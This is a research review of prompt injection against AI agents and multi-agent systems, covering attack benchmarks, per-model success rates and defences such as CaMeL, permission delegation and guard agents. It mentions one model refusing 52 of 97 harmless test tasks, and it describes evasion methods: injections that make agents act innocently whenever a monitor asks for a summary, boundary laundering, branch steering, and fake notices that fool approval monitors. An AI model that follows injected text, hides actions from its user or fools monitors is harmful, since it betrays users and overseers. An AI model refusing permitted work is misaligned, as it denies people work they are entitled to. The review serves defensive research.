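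| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Over 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
| Secret checks | Uses a hidden test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 76% to 95% for MELON; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel |

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had an attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks and 96% against the search method. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, MELON treats the tool output as containing an injection. The search method succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without access to its design. With access, the attacker produced injections that told the agent to behave innocently whenever its task was to summarise, and success rose to 95%.

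Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and deliberately didn't measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results show that successful attacks exist, but give little indication of how much effort they take. A filter that an attacker can break with a day of automated search may still stop someone who copied an injection from a website, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for this.

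The three training-based defences that failed relied on attacks prepared ahead of time, so their failure does not necessarily count against GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues draw on a decade of research into image classifiers, where training gave meaningful robustness only if new attacks were generated against the model as it learned. Self-play generates attacks in this way, and Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper. Even with image classifiers, the protection covered only the range of attacks used in training. Researchers could define that range precisely, for example as any change too small for a person to notice, but nobody has a comparable definition for everything an attacker might write in an email.

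In 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attacks on a selected set of scenarios and defences. The human testers together succeeded in every case, while automated search succeeded in 69%. Nine months later, Wallace and colleagues reported a result that points the other way, with GPT-Red succeeding 84% of the time and humans 13%. However, Nasr and colleagues pooled the successes of all their participants, while Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates.

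### What persistence finds

The scenarios that OpenAI rebuilt came from a three-week competition held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that concealed it.

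Participants carried out 8,648 successful attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, which gave little sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Competitors had advantages that most criminals would lack. They could read the conversation leading up to the injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But each attack had to work in a single turn. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the models, which may have made them easier to fool. In a later test, one model, Kimi K2, resisted slightly more attacks with reasoning than without it.

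Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, gave automated attackers more time. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. Each attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how the defender had responded in earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time. In 945 contests, the results were:

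| Defender | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Much of the increase could have come from retrying, without any learning. An attacker with a constant 1.2% chance per round would break Gemini in about 17% of contests by round 15. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none.

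When the defender could also remember earlier rounds, attack success fell from 57% to 31%. Attackers given instructions suited to a continuing conversation succeeded even less often, at 15%. An agent that handles each message in a fresh session lacks this protection because it can't notice that the same sender has just tried something similar.

The models also had very different weaknesses, which don't show up in the averages. In one scenario, attackers got Opus 4.6 to reveal a password in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In another, they got Gemini to accept a forged change to a reviewer's score in 26 of 60, compared with none for Opus and one for GPT-5.4. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling defenders to trust the original task over later text that contradicted it. On a smaller set of contests, successes with the forged score fell from 13 in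 45 to none, but password leaks stayed at 18 in 45, so a model that learns to distrust false authority can apparently still give away secrets.

These defenders only produced text and had no real tools, and the attackers were commercial models that sometimes refuse to write attacks. The number of successes was still rising at round 15, so the benchmark doesn't show where it would level off.

### Scores of recent models

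Newer models do considerably better on the tests their developers publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own attacks and on attacks from Gray Swan, which ran the public competition. Digital Applied (2026) lists results for Anthropic's models on coding tasks, taken from the June system card for Claude Fable 5.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
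|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect attacks, single attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board for agents | GPT-5.6 Sol: 52% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% |

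Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections, so that test can measure almost no further progress. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for the next versions, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again, but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, such as the one in the forged message to Vendy.

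Scores for a single model can vary widely from one setting to another. Willison (2026) described a challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw assistant to try to get a secret out of it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against obeying emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, which Willison took as a sign that the labs' training was working. But attackers broke the same model in 7.9% of contests in the multi-round benchmark.

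Opus 4.6 did worse again when operating a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card, in which attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. In a constrained coding environment, they never succeeded. If the attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, so some scenarios must have been far harder to break than others. Even an average for one kind of task may therefore be of little use in judging how vulnerable a particular agent is.

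### How far the resistance carries

A very low failure rate against a company's own attacker shows that the company has fixed most of the weaknesses that attacker can find. This is useful, especially when the attacker is as capable as GPT-Red, but it doesn't measure the failure rate against other attackers.

By a rough comparison, some of the improvement from Sol to Astra carried over to outside attacks, but much of it did not. Failures fell eighteenfold against OpenAI's own indirect attacks but only about threefold against Gray Swan's. OpenAI counted single attempts, while Gray Swan counted any success in 15. With 15 independent attempts at OpenAI's rates, attackers would succeed about 44% of the time against Sol and 3% against Astra, which is still a fourteenfold fall. Gray Swan's test used 1,810 attacks selected from earlier competitions, so an attacker who adapted to Astra might succeed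 more often than the 8.5% measured there.

Of these tests, the message-board test is the closest to a multi-agent system. An agent working on a browsing task could reach a simulated board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and 3.77% of its indirect ones succeeded against Sol, but Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of trials. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. The result still shows that a model can score very well against a strong attacker and have a serious weakness in a situation the attacker's scenarios didn't cover. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of trials, compared with 84% for Sol, and never followed its instructions.

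GPT-Red's training also leaves out much of what an attacker could do inside a multi-agent system. GPT-Red could usually change only one tool response or a few unimportant files, and it could never change privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. An attacker who has already compromised one agent may be able to send several messages that support each other, or write to files that other agents trust. A model trained with GPT-Red might still resist such attacks, but its scores provide little evidence either way.

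Images are another gap. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text, and less on attacks that unfold over several turns. It can still make images, and in one example it produced a convincing coffee receipt with a hostile web address on it. Human testers will continue to cover image and multi-turn attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

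Other evidence on whether images make models more vulnerable is mixed. In the public competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it worked from screenshots and 8.9% when it called tools. Across all models, however, attacks succeeded more often against tool use (4.8%) than against computer use (3.1%). Screenshots seem to be a particular problem for some models, and the graphical interface results suggest that Opus 4.6 was one of them.

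The best evidence on long conversations in Astra's system card concerns jailbreaks. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that could adapt over many turns and were quite different from those used in training, and it did better than earlier models. This is encouraging for injection too, since similar training produced both kinds of resistance, but a user arguing with a chatbot differs from a hostile document that an agent reads fifty steps into a task.

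### Who gains from automated attack search

OpenAI has some clear advantages over outside attackers. It can run GPT-Red against a model before release, with far more attempts than an outsider could make unnoticed. During training, GPT-Red often gets the probability that the defending model gave each word, which shows whether a failed attack came close to working. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red private, while its benefits reach everyone who switches to a model trained against it.

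Attackers don't need GPT-Red to automate their work, though. Letting GPT-5.5, a public model, test drafts on a target made it much more effective. In the multi-round benchmark, all three attackers were models that anyone could pay to use. Jain and colleagues found that the three together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. This took three times as many contests, so the gain may have come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of attackers, but it suggests that one company's attacker will miss attacks that another would find.

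Attackers could also try to save money by practising on a free model and using the successful attacks on other models. The competition data suggest that this works poorly against the most resistant models. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other direction, Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replayed successful attacks. Those developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

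Automated search for attacks therefore probably helps defenders most when they use the newest models from companies that can afford to train against it. It is likely to hurt people who keep older or weaker models, because an attack found at great expense against a strong model may work on theirs without further search. Many multi-agent systems could contain both kinds, with a strong model coordinating and cheaper ones reading web pages and files. The agents that read hostile text first would then have the least training to resist it.

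## The case that system design can contain attacks

A system whose weakest models read hostile text first can still be reasonably safe if those models have little power to do harm. Researchers who favour this approach assume that attackers will eventually fool some model, and they try to limit the damage. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treats this damage as a problem of authorisation, because an agent without an external communication tool can't leak documents, whatever an attacker writes to it. A rule in the prompt is a poor substitute for withholding the tool, because the model may ignore it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that engineers have spent decades building secure systems out of unreliable parts, and predicts that the same methods will eliminate a large fraction of attacks on agents.

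OpenAI also recommends limits, despite its heavy investment in training. Its March post, *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), compares injection with social engineering, or manipulating people into handing over money or secrets. One real attack on ChatGPT looked like a routine email about a company restructuring. It told the assistant that it had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing. Filters usually miss such emails because detecting them is about as hard as detecting a lie.

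Companies already expect some customers to lie to get refunds, so their customer service software caps what a member of staff can give away. OpenAI suggests applying the same controls to an agent that a person in its position would have. This is a good argument for limits, but an agent may need tighter ones than a person. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a message that fools one will probably fool many others, whereas a con artist has to fool each employee separately. With a $50 cap on each refund, an attacker could still collect $500,000 from 10,000 conversations, so the company would also need to cap the total.

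### Restricting tools and isolating agents

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforces it through the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office tasks with injections planted in the data. They ran the agent in an isolated compartment with a separate channel to each tool it could use. One version had channels to every tool, and the other had channels only to the tools its task needed. Fewer attacks succeeded in the restricted version. The model saw the same list of tools in both, so the reduction came from the kernel rather than the model's judgement.

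Least privilege works less well when the task requires a dangerous tool, as when an agent that answers email has to be able to send it. Developers can then look for dangerous combinations of sources and sinks, which OpenAI calls source-sink analysis. A source is anything through which an attacker can influence the agent, such as a web page, and a sink is an ability that could do harm, such as sending data to a third party. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard covers one such combination. If the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

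Sandboxes limit the damage from code that an agent runs. They let users skip many approval prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this is safe only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. A sandbox also protects the host computer more than it protects other agents, because an agent that can still send messages from inside it can still pass on an injection.

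### CaMeL: a planner that can't read and a reader that can't act

Willison proposed in 2023 that developers split an agent into two models, one that acts and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, the design later researchers have studied most closely. CaMeL has three main parts, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). A planner model sees the user's request but no emails or web pages, and writes a short program for the whole task. A reader model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything computed from that value.

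Suppose a user writes, "Send Dana the pricing document. Her new address is in the latest email from the conference organisers." An attacker has sent an email that appears to come from the organisers. It tells the assistant to forward the document to a second recipient and gives one of the attacker's addresses as Dana's.

1. The planner writes a program from the user's request alone: fetch the email, have the reader find Dana's address, open the document, and send it to that address.
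2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside.
3. The reader reads the order to forward the document to a second recipient. It has no way to send anything, and the program has no step for a second recipient, so the order has no effect.
4. The reader also looks for Dana's address, finds the attacker's, and returns it. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the email.
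5. The interpreter opens the pricing document, whose label lists the people who may read it.
6. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that documents may go only to people on their lists. The attacker's address isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks the call.

Separating the planner from the reader stopped the order to add a recipient, but only the labels and the policy stopped the false address. If Dana's real new address were also missing from the list, the interpreter would block it too until the user approved it.

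CaMeL's strongest guarantee limits which actions the agent can take. Outside text can't add a step to the program, though it can change the values the program uses and influence which existing branches the interpreter follows. How well CaMeL protects those values depends on the policies people have written for it.

Both guarantees also depend on correct labels and a trustworthy request. If a user pastes a hostile email into the request, the planner reads it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two ways for information to leak past the labels, one through indirect dependencies between values and one through errors that an attacker can trigger. An indirect dependency arises if, for example, a program visits a website only when a private figure is above a certain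 level. The website's owner can then learn something about the figure from the visit, even though the program never sends it.

Tracking data is harder in agents that don't follow a fixed program. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) lists three difficulties: a model may paraphrase hostile text, base a decision on it without repeating any of it, or save it to memory and use it in a later session. The paper's tracker is meant to handle all three, but it works offline, so it's more useful for investigating an attack than for stopping one.

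### What the limits cost in unfinished tasks

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Many companies would accept these drawbacks, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL's design because few of its tasks require an agent to change its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do.

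The researchers wrote 60 tasks in which the agent also has to follow a helpful instruction from outside, such as a message on a checkout page asking it to log in first. The table gives results for GPT-4o, except in the MetaSecAlign row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 38% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 55% | 9% |
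| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks proposed changes to it | 30% | 1% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the tools at the start | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions as the task goes on | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program in advance | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL almost inevitably scored zero, because every task required something its design forbids. Asking the user for confirmation is the usual way round this, but the researchers told agents never to do so. The benchmark shows that CaMeL is unsuitable for open-ended work, but it can't show how much office work is open-ended. MetaSecAlign looks like the best compromise in the table, but the test used one generic attack, and Nasr and colleagues had nearly always broken the same defence with an adaptive attack.

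Planners can recover some of the lost usefulness by preparing for more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner can't know what will appear. The planner wrote programs with about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

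The extra branches also gave attackers more to exploit. Most of the programs included steps for dismissing a cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The reader mistook it for a real one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website while still following its program. The researchers call this attack branch steering. Labels and policies are little help against it because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, so it has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

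Some ordinary requests fit badly with any design that keeps outside text away from decisions. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The agent can't do this unless the sender's text can change the calendar. They think the deepest open problem in the field is determining which of these tasks can be secured.

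### Why protecting each agent doesn't protect the system

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that running CaMeL inside every agent leaves a gap in a multi-agent system's security. They built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

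The database agent and the coordinator both handled the records as untrusted data, and neither changed its program. The coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the whole request as trusted, including the attacker's instruction. It wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any tree of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data will have some user request that lets outside text change an agent's plan.

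Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving planner sees the instruction and the names, but not the values. For example, the coordinator would write "send the provided content to the recipient" and attach the summary as a named value. The interpreter blocks any message whose instruction depends on something a tool returned, and it keeps the labels on the values as they pass from agent to agent.

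The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Success rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
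|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 28% | 7% |

Fable 5's completion figures leave out the 52 of 97 harmless tasks that it refused to do, possibly because it recognised a security test.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most security and lost about two-thirds of their usefulness. GPT-5.5's usefulness fell by 21 percentage points, with no measurable gain in security, because it had already resisted every attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 doesn't need protection, because the attacks were fixed. For the newest models, then, the benefit of multi-CaMeL would come from protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. The loss of usefulness may shrink as models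 get better at planning, although Fable 5 lost about 20 points on a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks.

The 0.2% of attacks that still succeeded all got through by boundary laundering, although nobody had designed them to, and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it deliberately. Multi-CaMeL closes the gap only when agents are arranged in a tree, where each takes instructions from a single parent. The researchers leave open how to extend the guarantee to agents that message each other as equals, share a memory or work in loops. Their interpreter also misses some of the indirect dependencies that CaMeL misses.

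### What permissions must carry from agent to agent

Keeping instructions apart from data doesn't settle what the receiving agent may do. *When Child Inherits* had already shown the danger of subagents that take over nearly all their parent's access. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that the authority at every step trace back to a grant by a person. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, specify what such a grant should contain:

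- the agent that holds it, and the purpose it serves
- the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, and the destinations it may send to
- how many more times the agent may delegate
- whether anyone has cancelled the grant, or any grant it came from

An agent can pass on only part of what it has. Write *L*, *O* and *S* for the permitted kinds of data, operations and destinations, and *d* for the number of further delegations allowed. A child's grant is valid only if

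*L*(child) ⊆ *L*(parent), *O*(child) ⊆ *O*(parent), *S*(child) ⊆ *S*(parent) and *d*(child) < *d*(parent),

and if its purpose falls within the parent's.

In their example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the coordinator gives the formatting to a helper agent. A hostile clause in the contract tells the reader to send all the restrictive covenants to an outside address. The helper has permission to send text only to the user, so a monitor outside the model blocks the transmission. The helper also can't create another agent with permission to send to more destinations. If the user cancels the job, the helper loses its permission, even if it is still in a queue and starts work later.

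Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five kinds of office work with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attackers obtained private data in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 of 45 with it. The agents completed all 45 harmless runs with the monitor on. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent was allowed to post comments that outsiders could read. The monitor checked the type of data and the destination but not the text, so it couldn't distinguish a useful comment from one containing a secret. The researchers prove that any monitor that ignores content has this weakness whenever outsiders can see a permitted destination.

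Their results also depend on somebody writing the user's original grant correctly. When they added one unnecessary outside address to the grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as intended.

### Agents that belong to different owners

Multi-CaMeL and DelegateGuard both assume that one piece of software can check every agent, but nobody can run that software when the agents belong to different companies. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that companies can still pass fixed limits to each other. A signed record can show that a named person authorised a payment of up to $500, and the receiving company can check the signature. But the signature doesn't force that company to respect the limit in its own systems.

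Judgements about what the user wanted are much harder for another company's system to rely on. Suppose one company's agent is 90% confident that a purchase matches its user's intentions and passes on that number. The other company's agent could trust the number blindly, try to repeat the judgement without having seen the conversation, or ask for the conversation, which would expose the user's private data. Bhatia and Neuman think that a bare score is worse than none if the recipient trusts it, because it looks like a fact that somebody has checked. They conjecture that no design can avoid the choice between these three options.

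Bhatia and Neuman also describe how a successful defence can hurt the user. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a rental apartment, and the letting agency's agent, perhaps after an injection, then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. The user's security software correctly stops the transaction, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or handed over the documents to save the money. Bhatia and Neuman suggest attaching a recovery step to the permission itself, so that whoever stops the job also knows how to undo it, but they worry that easy recovery would make developers careless about preventing mistakes.

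### The study of 14 attack routes

The broadest test of layered defences is in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper by Paul and Nandy. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, then attacked it through 14 routes with 50 payloads each. Three routes went through the user's input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents, and three through the coordinator's decisions. The agents' prompts already contained warnings, and they added four defences: signed messages with a record of their origin, checks on text entering and leaving each agent, tools restricted by role, and a detector for unusual patterns of communication. They report that the four together cut attack success from 31.2% to 4.2%.

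| Route | Prompt warnings only | Restricted tools added | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Coordinator's decisions | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |

The 4.2% doesn't quite match these figures, which average about 3.2% across the 14 routes. A more important limitation is that Paul and Nandy revised failed payloads until they got past the warnings in the prompts, but never revised them to get past the four defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. They also used models from 2024 and didn't report how many legitimate tasks the defended system completed.

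Of the four defences, restricting tools is the clearest example of containment. It stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but on its own it lowered average attack success only from 31% to 26%, the smallest reduction of the four. The remaining attacks presumably used permitted tools or corrupted the agents' results. Signing alone cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, which is surprising, since a compromised agent can sign messages too. Much of the remaining improvement came from classifiers and detectors, which adaptive attackers have often defeated. The study therefore gives only modest support to the view that hard limits can contain a model that has accepted an injected instruction.

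Adaptive tests of hard limits are scarce. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small one on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B and part of AgentDojo. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then tried to fool the model that writes Progent's permissions by disguising the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, but attack success fell further, to 2.6%. The disguise may have made the demand less persuasive to the agent itself, so this could have been a weak attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

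### Permitted actions and tired approvers

Attackers can sometimes succeed without any forbidden step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the permission prompt does not describe the file's contents.

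In an experiment, 80 volunteers approved or rejected requests like this one. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a full log of the agent's actions, and 24.2% with a display that traced the file back to the raw invoices. The difference between the log and the display could be due to chance. With the display, participants took about twice as long to decide as with the ordinary prompt and rejected slightly more legitimate requests.

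Real users would probably do worse. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and the participants had nothing else to do, whereas someone at work might approve hundreds of harmless requests before seeing an attack. Even at 24.2%, an attacker with five independent chances would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) considers limiting the number of requests and locking the agent out after several refusals, which would give an attacker fewer chances.

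The same paper's approval system showed users about 0.75 approval prompts per harmless AgentDojo task, so someone who delegated 40 such tasks a day would answer about 30. Users of file-handling agents can face hundreds in one session, and many stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns developers not to mistake repeated approval for growing trust, because users may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

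Software may be better than people at catching forbidden combinations of permitted steps. Hossain and colleagues also used their tracking system to block actions automatically. For one agent, this cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The user still has to state the restriction. If the user in the invoice example had forgotten to say "summary totals only", the software would have had no restriction to enforce on the report.

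### False answers

An injection can also do harm without causing any action. If a user asks CaMeL when a delivery will arrive and a hostile email gives the wrong date, the reader will extract that date and the agent will report it. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly left such attacks outside CaMeL's aims, and Narisetty and colleagues expect the problem to grow as people act on more agent-written text. In a multi-agent system, the false date might pass through several summaries before anyone uses it. Labels could help a little by letting the software show the user that the answer came from a stranger's email, but they can't show whether the email is true.

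## Checking the messages that agents send each other

A false delivery date doesn't violate any permissions, so software that only enforces permissions won't catch it. A defender also has to check what the agents tell each other. A system with several agents allows some checks that a single agent doesn't. Developers can place a guard agent between the others, look for signs that one agent has misled another, or teach agents to distrust odd requests from other agents. Lee and Tiwari's proposal to label each message with the agent that wrote it has a similar purpose. However, the checkers are often language models too, so the text that fools the agents may also fool them.

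### Guard agents

A guard agent reads other agents' messages or answers and can block or rewrite them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025) built two versions in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. In one, a coordinator screens each request before the main model sees it. In the other, a guard checks the main model's answer before the user gets it. They tried 55 injections on systems running two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. Without a guard, 20% to 30% of the attacks succeeded, and none succeeded with one.

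A simple filter that looked for fixed patterns also stopped every attack. Hossain and colleagues had taken those patterns from the same collection of injections, so the perfect scores mostly show that the attacks were easy to recognise. The researchers also reported no false alarm rate for legitimate requests.

In a harder test, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026, *INFA-GUARD*) got mixed results from a guard agent called Inspector, which corrects messages between agents. On common-sense questions, Inspector cut the share of misled agents from 59% to 27% when the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79% to 76% when they ran on Qwen3-235B. Inspector ran on GPT-4o both times. It read more than twice as much text as all the agents it guarded combined.

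Attackers can also use prompt injection against the guard model. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, studied models that approve or block an agent's payments. The agent attached a note to each payment, and some notes contained a fake security notice saying the supplier was under investigation. Small open models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 obeyed these notices and blocked correct payments. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored them in all but one case. A company that uses a cheap guard model to save money may therefore be adding a weak point. When Zanolini hid the notes from the small models, their error rates fell almost to normal, so it also helps to show a guard only the information it needs.

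### INFA-GUARD, a detector that uses the network

Graph-based detectors examine which agents exchange messages as well as what the messages contain. Zhou and colleagues' detector, INFA-GUARD, distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which the attacker doesn't control but whose answers were right at first and are now wrong. Removing only the attackers isn't enough, because infected agents can go on misleading others.

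The detector works as follows.

1. After each round of conversation, a small model turns every reply and message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each agent, the detector combines the latest embedding, the change since the previous round, and the average over all rounds. A sudden change may mean that another agent has misled this one.
3. A graph neural network, which combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours, estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected.
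4. The software checks these estimates against the network. Infection has to come from a neighbour, so if an agent looks infected but its neighbours all look clean, one of the estimates is probably wrong. The software clears the agent if it is far from any known attacker and its infection probability isn't rising. Otherwise, it flags the most suspicious neighbour.
5. The software replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. GPT-4o rewrites the replies of infected agents to remove misleading content.
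6. The agents begin the next round with the corrected replies.

The detector learns the rule about neighbours during training. For an agent with infection probability *p*, the training software adds a penalty proportional to

*p*(1 − *a*)²(1 − *b*)²,

where *a* is the highest attacker probability among its neighbours and *b* is the highest infection probability. Suppose *p* is 0.9. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the penalty is 0.59. If one neighbour is very likely an attacker, so that *a* is 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.007.

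Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. In the prompt injection tests, hostile agents argued for wrong answers to questions. The other two attacks misused tools or planted false information in memory. The table gives the share of GPT-4o-mini agents in randomly connected networks that behaved wrongly after three rounds. G-Safeguard is an earlier graph-based detector that cuts suspected attackers off from the other agents.

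| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Injection, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Injection, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tool misuse | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-GUARD also did better on average than the other defences in chains, trees and stars. Without retraining, it cut the share from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. It added less than 10% to the amount of text the models processed, far less than Inspector did. Some of the remaining failures may be ordinary errors, since a wrong answer counts as a successful attack whatever caused it.

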